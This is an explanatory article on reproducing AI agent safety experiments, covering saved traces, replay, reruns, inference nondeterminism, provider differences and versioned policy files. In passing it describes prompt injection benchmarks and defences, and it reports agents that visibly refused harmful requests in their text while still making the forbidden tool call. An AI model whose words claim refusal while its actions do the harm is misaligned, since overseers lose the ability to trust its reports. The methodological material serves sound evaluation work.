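# Reproducible AI safety experiments: policy files, starting states, seeds, manifests and traces

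## What does it mean to reproduce an AI agent safety experiment?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads files, sends email, runs code or fills in web forms, and the result of each action goes back to the model before it produces the next one. The software around the model, called the harness (or sometimes the scaffold), builds the prompts, executes the tool calls and ends the run. An agent safety experiment runs the model and harness in a test environment and counts how often the agent does something forbidden, usually to compare two models, two safeguards or two sets of rules. Reproducing the experiment means checking that count, but researchers use "reproduce" for at least four different checks, and a result can pass one and fail another.

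In an invented example, a company has an office agent with email and file tools. Under policy v1, the agent may email anyone. Policy v2 adds the rule that a person must approve any email to an outside address. The company's testers write 400 tasks, such as summarising a contract or sending a supplier the delivery dates, and run the agent on all of them under each policy. They use a simulated approver, which sometimes passes a message with the wrong attachment. The unsafe action is sending a private file outside the company. The agent does this in 24 runs under v1 and 12 under v2, so the unsafe-action rate, the share of runs with that action, falls from 6 per cent to 3 per cent.

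A run here is one attempt at one task, from the starting state (the files, inbox, clock and everything else the run can read or be affected by) to the end. Its trace is the full record of prompts, outputs, tool calls, results, state changes, errors and timing. Each policy is one arm of the experiment, or one of the conditions being compared. The comparison is also an ablation, because the arms differ in a single rule and the testers hold everything else fixed. A seed is the number that initialises a random generator and so determines the sequence it produces; the test environment might use one to fill the inbox with names and messages. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. It changes if any byte changes, so two teams can check whether they have the same policy file by comparing hashes.

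Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript", and it distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. For the office agent, the outcome is likewise what the outgoing mail contains, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

### Where the demand comes from

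The idea that a computational result should come with the means to rebuild it is older than machine learning's interest in it. Schwab, Karrenbach and Claerbout recall that in the mid-1980s, researchers in their Stanford geophysics laboratory usually could not reproduce their own computations a few months after finishing a project, at least not "without considerable agony". As a remedy, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992), in *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, described documents with a button in the figure caption that reran the programs and redrew the figure. They tested reproducibility by deleting the figures, issuing the command to rebuild them, and checking whether the same illustrations came back. They wrote that judging reproducibility no longer took an expert and that "a clerk can do it". They also labelled the figures that could not be reproduced. In a progress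 report with 246 illustrations, somewhat more than half were reproducible, and the rest were mostly line drawings, or came from other sites or from the group's parallel computer.

In *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, Buckheit and Donoho (1995) summarized Claerbout's view that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the complete software environment and the instructions that generated the figures. In one embarrassing incident they described, an author had forgotten which parameters produced the picture in his published article and thought it best to leave the text vague. In another, a professor and a student spent days unable to tell whether the fault lay in the idea, the code, the parameters or the way the student displayed the results, because the professor could not examine the student's computing environment.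 Two teams that disagree about an agent's unsafe-action rate face much the same problem.

NeurIPS, the largest machine learning research conference, introduced a reproducibility programme in 2019 with a code submission policy, a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers, and a checklist for authors. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, report that the share of papers with code rose from under 50 per cent to nearly 75 per cent in a year, and that participants signed up to reproduce 173 papers. On the checklist, 87 per cent of submissions claimed to define their statistics clearly, yet 36 per cent declared error bars not applicable. Pineau and colleagues could not establish whether the programme made the papers better. They cite a study by Raff of 255 manuscripts, in which 85 per cent of results replicated when the original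 authors helped and 4 per cent when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been readier to help, but a gap that wide suggests that papers leave out much of what a reproducer needs.

In an agent experiment, the traces fail the delete-and-rebuild test. If the office experiment's table is deleted, a script can rebuild it from the traces, but nobody can rebuild deleted traces exactly, because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently on the next call. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) therefore propose treating the saved records of runs, rather than the scores, as the unit of reproducibility in agent research.

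### Recomputing the table from saved traces

The least demanding check is to recompute the published numbers from the saved traces, without running an agent. For the office experiment, this means applying the reporting rule (the procedure that turns traces into the published number, including how it counts crashed runs) to the 800 traces and checking whether the results are 24 and 12. The testers must have saved every trace, including those from crashed and abandoned runs; a list of the runs they planned; the code of the reporting rule; and the grader's verdicts if a language model did the grading. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a safety benchmark for agent harnesses, comes with run records that give the revisions of the test case and harness, the model identifier, the inference settings, the grader's verdict and whether the run passed a validity filter. Together, these should be enough to recompute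 every table in the paper.

Results recomputed from the same data and code should agree exactly, or nearly so. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) sets "near bitwise agreement" as the expectation in many such cases. Exact agreement shows that the table follows from the records. It does not show whether the agent would behave the same way if run again, and it does not reveal grading errors, because the same wrong verdicts are reproduced.

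Saved traces also let other people use old runs to answer new questions. Masters and colleagues examined the public records of GAP, a benchmark of tool-using agents that face harmful requests, and looked at the 4,855 responses whose text counted as safe. In 1,002 of them, the agent had made a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those it had also visibly refused the request in its text. If the release had included only the text or only a score, they would have had to pay to repeat all the runs to find this out.

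### Replaying a recorded run

Suppose the agent emailed a salary spreadsheet to a supplier in one v1 run, and an engineer wants to watch it happen again. In a replay, the harness runs again but uses the recorded answer wherever the original run called the model or a tool. The testers must therefore have saved every input that could differ next time: each model output, each tool result, the clock readings, and the version of the harness code. If the replay follows the same steps to the same email, the record is complete and the software treats the same inputs in the same way. The replay doesn't show how often the agent does this, because the model never runs.

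*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that used such records to replay six failures without calling a model, with bit-identical results 20 times over. The system can also replay part of a run from the record and execute the rest live with new code, so an old incident can be used to test a repair. When Chawla and Koul planted faults in the tools' safeguards, these partial replays caught every fault that let the recorded unsafe action through. Replaying every call from the record caught none, because the faulty code never ran. The trial was small, with six incidents and simulated model calls, but the reason full replay missed the faults does not depend on the sample.

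Some tools use "replay" in a much narrower sense. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has five replay modes, three of which only read the record. Its "exact" mode produces a report on whether a run qualifies for exact replay. The stated reason for these limits is that hosted models drift, so sending the same prompt next month "is a new experiment". *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also doesn't claim that live model calls are reproducible, and instead reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. The exception is a local model serving one request at a time with a fixed seed, which did repeat exactly.

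Replay cannot show how the spreadsheet run would have gone under policy v2, because the saved outputs are responses to v1 prompts. Once the prompt changes, the model has to run live, and it may try to open files that the original run never opened. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of tool responses is then not enough, and that the experimenter needs either a frozen environment that can handle new requests or an explicit rule for requests without a recorded match.

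### Rerunning the experiment

A rerun produces new traces. The testers give the same agent the same 400 tasks under both policies and compare the new rates with the old ones. This requires them to have kept more records. The survey *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists model versions and settings, prompts, tool versions, permissions, initial memory and environment state, the arrangement of agents if there are several, and execution traces. Most agents can't reproduce a result exactly, so a rerun counts as a successful reproduction if the two results differ by no more than chance would explain.

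That standard is easy to meet when the original result is imprecise. If the rerun of the office experiment gives 19 unsafe runs under v1 and 15 under v2, the improvement has shrunk from three percentage points to one. If all the runs are independent, this two-point change is about one standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so the results are compatible. Yet a manager who saw only the rerun would have little reason to adopt v2. A rerun is more informative when the testers fix the number of runs and the margin beforehand.

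Published reruns of safety tests differ in what they count as reproducing a result. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 of its 155 attack cases three times and found the overall attack success rate stable. In 27 of 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks changed by at most one. But each category had only two of these cases on average, so a change of one could be half the category. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) took 152 cases in which an agent built on Claude 4.5 Haiku had done harm after a harmless-looking instruction, and ran each five more times. Harm recurred in 57.6 per cent of these reruns. It recurred at least once in 87.5 per cent of the cases and never in the other 19. If every case had carried the same 57.6 per cent risk, nearly 99 per cent would have shown harm at least once in five reruns, so the risk must vary considerably between cases. Some harms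 were likely not to recur, because the cases were selected for having produced harm once.

### A new team with its own setup

In the most demanding check, another group tests the conclusion with its own apparatus. The group reads that an approval rule for outside email halves the leakage of private files, then builds its own office, writes its own tasks, perhaps picks another harness, and sees whether the conclusion holds. It needs no code from the first team, but it does need an exact statement of the claim, including what counted as a private file, what v2 required, which model ran, and what sort of tasks the 400 were. If the results agree, the finding does not depend on one team's software, and a company with a different office learns far more than it would from a rerun.

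Different harnesses will probably give different results. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), the same six model variants solved an average of 2.14 to 9.27 per cent of coding problems, depending on the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that scores, including safety scores, describe a model and harness as a pair.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) is the largest attempt of this kind on safety incidents. It reports 108 replications in new simulations with five current models. Seven of nine multi-agent replications supported the original account, as did seven of fifteen that concerned attacks through the software supply chain. Eleven of twelve incidents of prompt injection, in which hostile text in a document or web page hijacks the agent, did not reproduce. In the repetitions, every replication that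 had caused harm caused it again and every harmless one stayed harmless, so random variation between runs does not explain the differences from the original reports. Newer models may resist old attacks, or a simulation may lack whatever made the attack work. In 30 replications, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies to the incident condition, and these replies do not show whether the agent would have behaved safely.

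The official vocabulary does little to distinguish these checks. The National Academies use "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting them from studies that each gather their own data. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from ACM, the main professional society for computing, uses "reproduced" when a different team uses the same setup and "replicated" when a different team uses a different setup. ACM had these two definitions the other way around until that year. If an outside group reruns the office experiment with the original files, the result is a reproduction in ACM's terms but a replication in the National Academies' terms, because the group gathers new data. Naming the check is safer than using either word alone.

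### Why safety experiments need it more than most

Because unsafe runs are rare, the whole case for policy v2 rests on a difference of 12 runs out of 800. If both policies had the same true rate of 4.5 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in twenty. The same gap would appear if a dozen v2 runs crashed just before sending the unsafe email and a script counted them as safe. Even if an arm has no unsafe runs in 400, its true rate could still be about 0.75 per cent. At that rate, an agent that handles thousands of emails a day would leak many files.

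The differences are also small compared with how much an unchanged agent's results vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on the same 500 coding problems, and the best and worst scores of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They warn that a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. Their agents solved between roughly a sixth and two thirds of the problems. A rate near 5 per cent varies less in absolute terms but more in proportion to its size, so noise has a larger effect on a proportional claim such as "v2 halves the leaks".

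Errors in an unsafe-action rate also matter more than errors in a coding score, because a company may use the rate to decide whether to release an agent, while a coding score that is two points too high leads to a disappointing purchase. In the European Union, the AI Act requires evaluations for general-purpose models that present systemic risk. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) observed that no standards yet existed for the quality of such evaluations and included reproducibility among the four properties they asked for. A regulator who receives the office table from the company that sells the agent has good reason to want the traces as well.

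Five practices make the checks possible, and each one guards against a particular failure:

- Versioning the policy file keeps two teams from testing different rules under the same name.
- Freezing the starting state keeps the leftovers of one run, such as a sent email or an edited file, from changing the next.
- Pairing the seeds, so that both arms get the same task with the same seed, keeps a lucky draw of inbox contents from passing for an effect of the policy.
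- Keeping a manifest, a machine-readable record of what the experiment was to run and what it did run, with hashes of its inputs, keeps missing runs and swapped files from going unnoticed.
- Computing the published tables from the raw traces by script keeps copying errors and undeclared exclusions out of the result.

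## Why do identical runs of an agent give different results?

Suppose the testers run the office agent twice on one task, with the same model, policy, files and inbox. A supplier has asked for delivery dates. In one run the agent attaches the delivery schedule, and in the other it attaches a folder that also holds a private contract. The difference may come from the way the software picks each word, rounding errors, other customers' traffic on the same server, an update to the model, or the tools. Testers can remove much of this variation if they run the model on their own machines, but they have far less control over a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers.

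### Drawing the next token

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is a setting known as the temperature. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. Say the agent is about to name the attachment and only two tokens are in contention, "schedule" with a score of 5 and "folder" with a score of 4. At a temperature of 1, the software draws "schedule" 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88 per cent of the time. The formula has no value at 0, so there the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

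An agent may take thousands of these steps in a run, and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unlucky draw early on can change everything after it.

On most servers, the same prompt doesn't give the same token scores every time. Runs can therefore differ even if testers fix the seed, so that every run gets the same random draws, or set the temperature to 0, so that there are no draws.

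### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, adds the other 4, and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

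Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example of 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰, which sum to either 0 or 0.1 depending on the order of addition. The lab also took eight numbers that cancel out exactly, shuffled them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

A model's scores come from many long sums, often with thousands of terms, and adding the terms in a different order changes the rounding and shifts the scores slightly. Usually the shift is too small to affect which token is chosen. A shift of 0.002 doesn't matter if "schedule" scores 5 and "folder" scores 4, but it can put "folder" ahead if the scores are 5.000 and 4.999. At temperature 0, the software picks the highest-scoring token however small its lead. Once two runs pick different tokens, their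 inputs differ, and their later scores differ by much more than rounding. Fixing the seed doesn't always prevent this, because a random draw can fall so close to the border between two tokens that a tiny change in the probabilities changes which one is selected.

### Other people's requests

Thinking Machines Lab thinks the timing of processor cores is mostly not why the order of addition changes between two runs of a language model on the same machine. In the common explanation that the lab disputes, a graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum among many cores, and the order depends on which core finishes first. When the lab's engineers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. The programs that compute a model's scores add in a fixed order, as long as everything they receive is the same.

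But a server also receives other people's requests, and it saves time by processing many together in a batch. The batch size varies with traffic. In a large batch, each core can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. A small batch has too few rows to keep every core busy, so the program splits each row among several cores and combines the partial sums. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The other rows should not affect the answer for that row, yet the two results differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms reached a million.

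The attachment the office agent picks can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Running the model on CPUs doesn't remove this dependence, because CPU servers also batch requests.

The lab showed this effect in plain text by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). It got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The most common complete response appeared only 78 times, so most of the outputs must have diverged later.

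### Making the arithmetic independent of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab fixes this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. Three operations in a typical model need this change: normalisation, which rescales numbers to a standard size; matrix multiplication; and attention, in which the model weighs the earlier tokens of the text. Attention is the hardest to change, because the server may also process a long prompt in several pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier step. The usual method might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 to keep four cores busy, and into a different number of pieces when the load changes. The lab's method always splits it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With all three operations changed, the 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

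Batch-invariant inference is slower. In a test with 1,000 short requests to a smaller model, the standard version of vLLM, an open-source inference engine (the software that serves a model), took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard version.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown from deterministic mode in SGLang, another open-source engine. The average slowdown was 34 per cent with two of the three attention programs it supports, and 45 to 55 per cent with the third. LMSYS compares its 34 per cent with the earlier figure of about 60, but its requests produced between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens each and the lab's produced about 100, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. In normal operation, a single prompt gave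 three or four different outputs over 50 trials with varying batch sizes, and in a harder test one prompt gave 18. In deterministic mode, each prompt gave only one output.

SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which makes runs repeatable at temperatures above 0. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires. Since the seed determines the random numbers, the same prompt and seed always give the same token. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the engine uses the seed 42 unless the user supplies another. A tester who switches on deterministic mode, keeps everything else fixed and repeats a task ten times without changing the seed will therefore get the same run ten times, and may mistake the agreement for reliability.

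vLLM and SGLang now each have a switch meant to stop batching from changing the output. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, output with the switch on does not depend on the size of the batch or the order of requests in it. *Batch Invariance* lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but the feature is still in beta. *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, a blog post, describes a vLLM test that should have produced equal outputs with the switch on but failed intermittently on one type of GPU and passed on others. Testers would do well to check the switch on their own hardware, and SGLang provides commands for doing so. They also need to keep the same hardware and software versions, because Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different GPU or a new release of the underlying library can change the numbers.

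### What hosted providers promise

Users of a hosted model depend on the controls the provider offers. In 2023 OpenAI described a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and configuration. OpenAI said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, request and fingerprint all matched. It expected infrastructure updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year. Microsoft, which offers both on its Azure service, warns that some variation is common even when the seed and fingerprint match.

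OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, marks the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated and repeats that determinism is "not guaranteed". In a thread on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reported finding no seed setting in the newer Responses interface. Cohere offers a seed and says that consecutive requests with the same seed will give the same tokens, but it adds that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. Such a seed is enough for short-term debugging, but hardly enough for another team to check the results a year later.

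Testers are also losing control over temperature. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if the user sets the temperature to anything but its default, so a tester can't request temperature 0.

Even where the provider accepts a setting, the harness may fail to pass it on. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes such a bug in the company's agent software. The code treated an explicit 0 as a blank field, so Claude ran at its default temperature, which is near 1. Anyone who used that version for an experiment "at temperature 0" has a configuration file that states the wrong temperature, and would need the requests the harness sent to confirm which temperature was used.

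### Models that change or disappear

A rerun next month may not reach the same model. Providers often sell a model under both a bare name and a dated name that identifies one fixed version, or snapshot. The model list in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* includes both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", but it has only bare names, such as "gpt-6-astra", for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families. These models may well stay the same for months, but a tester can't tell from the name, and the fingerprint, which was meant to reveal changes behind the name, is being phased out.

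Dated snapshots don't change, but providers eventually retire them. OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 19 February 2026, exactly a year after the date in its identifier, and requests to it now fail. Researchers can apply for continued access to that model and some other retired ones, which helps university groups more than companies that want to check a supplier's claims.

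A provider can shut down a model within months of an experiment that used it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested a method for ending evaluations early and used a GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot for one of nine validation runs in March 2026. OpenAI is due to shut down that snapshot on 23 October 2026, about seven months later. After that, anyone can still recompute the result from saved records, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the run. Testers who use an open-weight model can keep the weights and a hash of them.

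### Tools, networks and clocks

The agent also reacts to what its tools return, which can vary between runs. Suppose the harness sends two file searches at once and adds each result to the prompt as it arrives. If the second search finishes first in one run, the model receives the same results in a different order. If the mail server is slow and the harness stops waiting after 30 seconds, the agent gets an error message, tries again and may send the email twice. The provider of a hosted model may reject requests for a while because the testers have used up their quota, and the task may run out of time. The prompt also changes from day to day if it includes the current date.

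Even without any randomness in the model, runs can differ because live websites change, the clock shows a different time, or tool results arrive in a different order. A deterministic inference engine doesn't prevent these differences. Testers can replace live websites with saved copies, give the agent a simulated clock, and have the harness add tool results in a fixed order. Files left over from an earlier run can also make runs differ unless testers freeze the starting state.

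### What 60,000 coding runs showed

Reproducibility problems appeared earlier in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) reported difficulties in reproducing baselines, the existing methods against which researchers measure new ones. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) showed that expensive benchmarks had led researchers to make only a few runs per task. Agent benchmarks are also expensive, and according to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers run each task once.

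The team ran each of its own configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, in which automated tests decide whether the agent has repaired a real software problem from GitHub. The three models were Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two harnesses, a minimal one that the team wrote and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it. Each combination ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at 0. The twelve configurations produced 60,000 traces and 1.88 million tool calls. The first two models ran on the team's own vLLM servers and Devstral-2 on its developer's hosted service, so the results don't depend on one kind of server.

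A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, at temperature 0 as well as at higher temperatures. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored between 21.4 and 26.4 per cent at its recommended temperature of 0.6, and between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent at 0. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a run's score from the average, was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs and lower in none. With only ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by roughly a quarter, so I would not conclude that temperature 0 makes agents' scores vary more, but it looks unlikely to reduce the variation by much.

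Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of problems DeepSWE solved in the minimal harness from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent, but hardly changed Devstral-2's results. If a company tests its office agent at temperature 0 for reproducibility and then deploys it at 1, the leaks it measured may not match those of the deployed agent.

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the traces token by token. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of the trace. For DeepSWE in the minimal harness, the median point of divergence was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) thus delayed divergence by only a sentence or two in much longer runs.

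In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how a class in Django, a web framework, lets programs loop over pages of results. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, and the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first run inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed, while the second succeeded. Tools can't have caused the split, because neither run had called one yet. It is less certain that the phrase at token 94 decided the outcome, because each run went on to make many more choices that could have gone the other way. Testing this would require forcing each phrase in many runs and comparing the success rates.

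Much of the variation comes from problems that an agent solves on some attempts and not on others. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym solved 34.4 per cent of the problems in an average run. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts and only 15.5 per cent in all five. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the at-least-once figure from their ten runs. If *c* of *m* runs of a task succeeded, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

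$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* runs that contain no success. They average this over the tasks and regard it as an optimistic bound, since a programmer can retry until the tests pass. For unsafe actions it is the pessimistic one. If the office agent leaks a file in two of ten runs of a task, the estimated chance of at least one leak in five attempts is 78 per cent, and later good behaviour doesn't bring the file back.

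The results above all concern coding success. The closest safety measurements are the reruns in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* and *SkillSafetyBench*. The first covered only cases that had already gone wrong and the second was small, so neither gives a good estimate of how much a benchmark's overall unsafe-action rate varies between runs.

If each of the 400 office tasks carried the same 6 per cent risk of a leak under policy v1, the number of leaks would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of nearly 5. Ten repeats of the whole experiment would typically produce counts from about 17 to 31, a range wider than the gap of 12 between the two policies. The real variation would be smaller if a few tasks leaked nearly every time and the rest almost never. The coding results suggest a partial effect of this sort. DeepSWE's scores in R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.5 points,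 whereas equal chances on every problem would have given 2.1. Pilditch notes that evaluators need several attempts per item to distinguish a model's ability from sampling noise.

### Providers, settings and harnesses

Two experiments can also have identical descriptions but differ in ways that neither write-up mentions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a study of what changes benchmark scores by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch compared four popular software libraries for running GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found that they used different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. One model's score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight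 model, by up to 15.

The choice of provider made the largest difference. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and Epoch ran GPQA Diamond on GLM-4.6 through 15 of them. The model scored around 80 per cent through some providers and less than 40 through others. The causes were quota limits, empty or truncated replies, length limits lower than advertised, and settings that the provider's software transmitted wrongly. Newly released models tended to fare worse than established ones, so the problem is greatest when people are most eager for results. These gaps are much larger than the few points by which Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs differed, and repeating the runs doesn't reveal them, because a provider that cuts off long replies will do so every time.

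In a safety experiment, such faults can also make the agent look safer than it is, because an empty reply, like a crashed run, can be counted as safe. The agent may then appear safer the more often the provider fails. In a coding test, an empty reply lowers the score, so somebody may investigate.

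## What must a versioned policy file record?

Testers can't make a hosted model repeat its outputs, but they choose the rules it runs under and can keep them the same from run to run. A policy file records those rules in machine-readable form. In the office experiment, the file is also the treatment, which the testers deliberately change between the two arms. If another rule, prompt or limit changes along with the approval rule, they can't tell whether the approval rule caused the fall from 24 leaks to 12.

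### What governs the agent's conduct

The office agent starts every task with a system prompt, which contains its standing instructions and any written rules. The harness determines which tools it may call and with which arguments. The machine it runs on limits the files and network addresses it can reach. Some actions need approval above a threshold, such as payments over 500 euros, and the outcome then depends on who or what approves them. Many systems add an automatic guard, a second model with its own prompt that screens tool calls. The policy file must contain all of these or point to the files that do.

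Each of them can change the results. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents whose system prompt was a document of company rules on matters such as refunds and baggage. Removing the document cut GPT-4o's success rate on airline tasks from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent. On retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, the rate fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 per cent.

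*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow chat messages only to Alice. A language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent gathers information. The team tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, which use hostile text to hijack an agent. Without Progent, 39.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. With it, the rate was 2.5 per cent if the first set of rules stayed fixed, 1.0 per cent if the system accepted every revision automatically, and zero if a person reviewed the first rules and every revision that loosened them. "An agent protected by Progent" can therefore refer to several different experimental conditions. The rate also varied between 1 and 5 per cent depending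 on which model wrote the rules, with the agent's own model unchanged.

Results also depend on who approves the actions that a policy holds back. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) gave a coding agent risky instructions and used rules to hold dangerous programs for human inspection. The rules flagged 333 programs. Wang and colleagues inspected these themselves and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. A stricter or more hurried approver would probably have allowed a different number under the same rules.

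The file should also record the wording of refusals. When Progent blocks a tool call, it sends the agent a message with the reason and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments. The agent reads this message before its next step, so a blunter one might lead it to give up on the task.

### The office agent's two files

A short version of policy v1 might look like this in JSON, a common text format for settings:

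```json
{
  "system_prompt": "office-prompt.txt",
  "inside_domain": "example.com",
  "read_file": "allow",
  "email_inside": "allow",
  "email_outside": "allow",
  "anything_else": "deny",
  "network": ["mail.example.com"],
  "approver": "approver.json"
}
```

And this is v2:

```json
{
  "system_prompt": "office-prompt.txt",
  "inside_domain": "example.com",
  "read_file": "allow",
  "email_inside": "allow",
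  "email_outside": "ask",
  "anything_else": "deny",
  "network": ["mail.example.com"],
  "approver": "approver.json"
}
```

"Allow" lets a call through, "deny" blocks it, and "ask" holds it for the approver, whose model and prompt are in approver.json. Policy v1 never uses the approver, but naming it in both files keeps the difference to one line:

```diff
-  "email_outside": "allow",
+  "email_outside": "ask",
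```

The testers then hash each file with SHA-256, a widely used method that produces a 64-character hash. Suppose v1's hash begins with a41c and v2's with 7e90.

The testers do not change the system prompt. If they also added a sentence telling the agent to be careful with outside email, v2 would combine two treatments, and they would need a third arm to separate the effects. Changing the prompt would also reduce the benefit of giving both arms the same seeds.

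A hash shows that two files differ but not whether the difference matters, so people also need version numbers. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each task in a public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks a version such as 2-C. The number goes up when results may no longer be comparable with earlier ones, and the letter goes up when a change affects how users call the task. For the office policies, a change to the approval rule would raise the number, while renaming a setting without changing its effect would raise only the letter.

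### Same rules, different hashes

If an editor reorders the settings in the v2 file or changes their indentation, the hash changes even though the rules stay the same, and an outside team might think it has the wrong policy. Testers can avoid this by converting every file to a canonical format before hashing it, with settings in alphabetical order, no optional spaces, and one way of writing numbers and special characters. The conversion must not sort lists whose order matters, such as rules that the software tries from top to bottom.

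Canonical formatting doesn't help if two files express the same permissions through different rules. One file might allow email to Ann and to Bob in separate rules, and another might allow both in a single rule. Shi and colleagues compare policies by what they permit. If $A(P)$ is the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ adds no permissions when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

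They check this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ doesn't. Running the check in both directions shows whether two policies allow exactly the same calls. For the office agent, v2 is narrower than v1 if a call that needs approval counts as not allowed.

Two policies can pass in both directions and still affect the agent differently, because $A(P)$ leaves out the messages for blocked calls. In Progent, the first forbidding rule that matches a call determines the message, so swapping two such rules can change what the agent reads without changing what it may do. A hash of the canonical file would change with the swap, so it is the safer record. A solver is more useful for explaining why two hashes differ.

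### Same file, different rules

A change to the agent's rules is harder to notice when the policy file's hash stays the same. The v2 file names office-prompt.txt but doesn't contain it, so someone could rewrite the prompt without changing the hash.

Rules can also depend on code. In AgentSpec, each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The rule contains only the name of the check, which a separate Python function carries out. If a programmer changes the function so that a new employee counts as family, the agent can pay that employee without asking, but the rule file's hash stays the same. Another response has a language model re-examine the planned action, so the model's version matters too.

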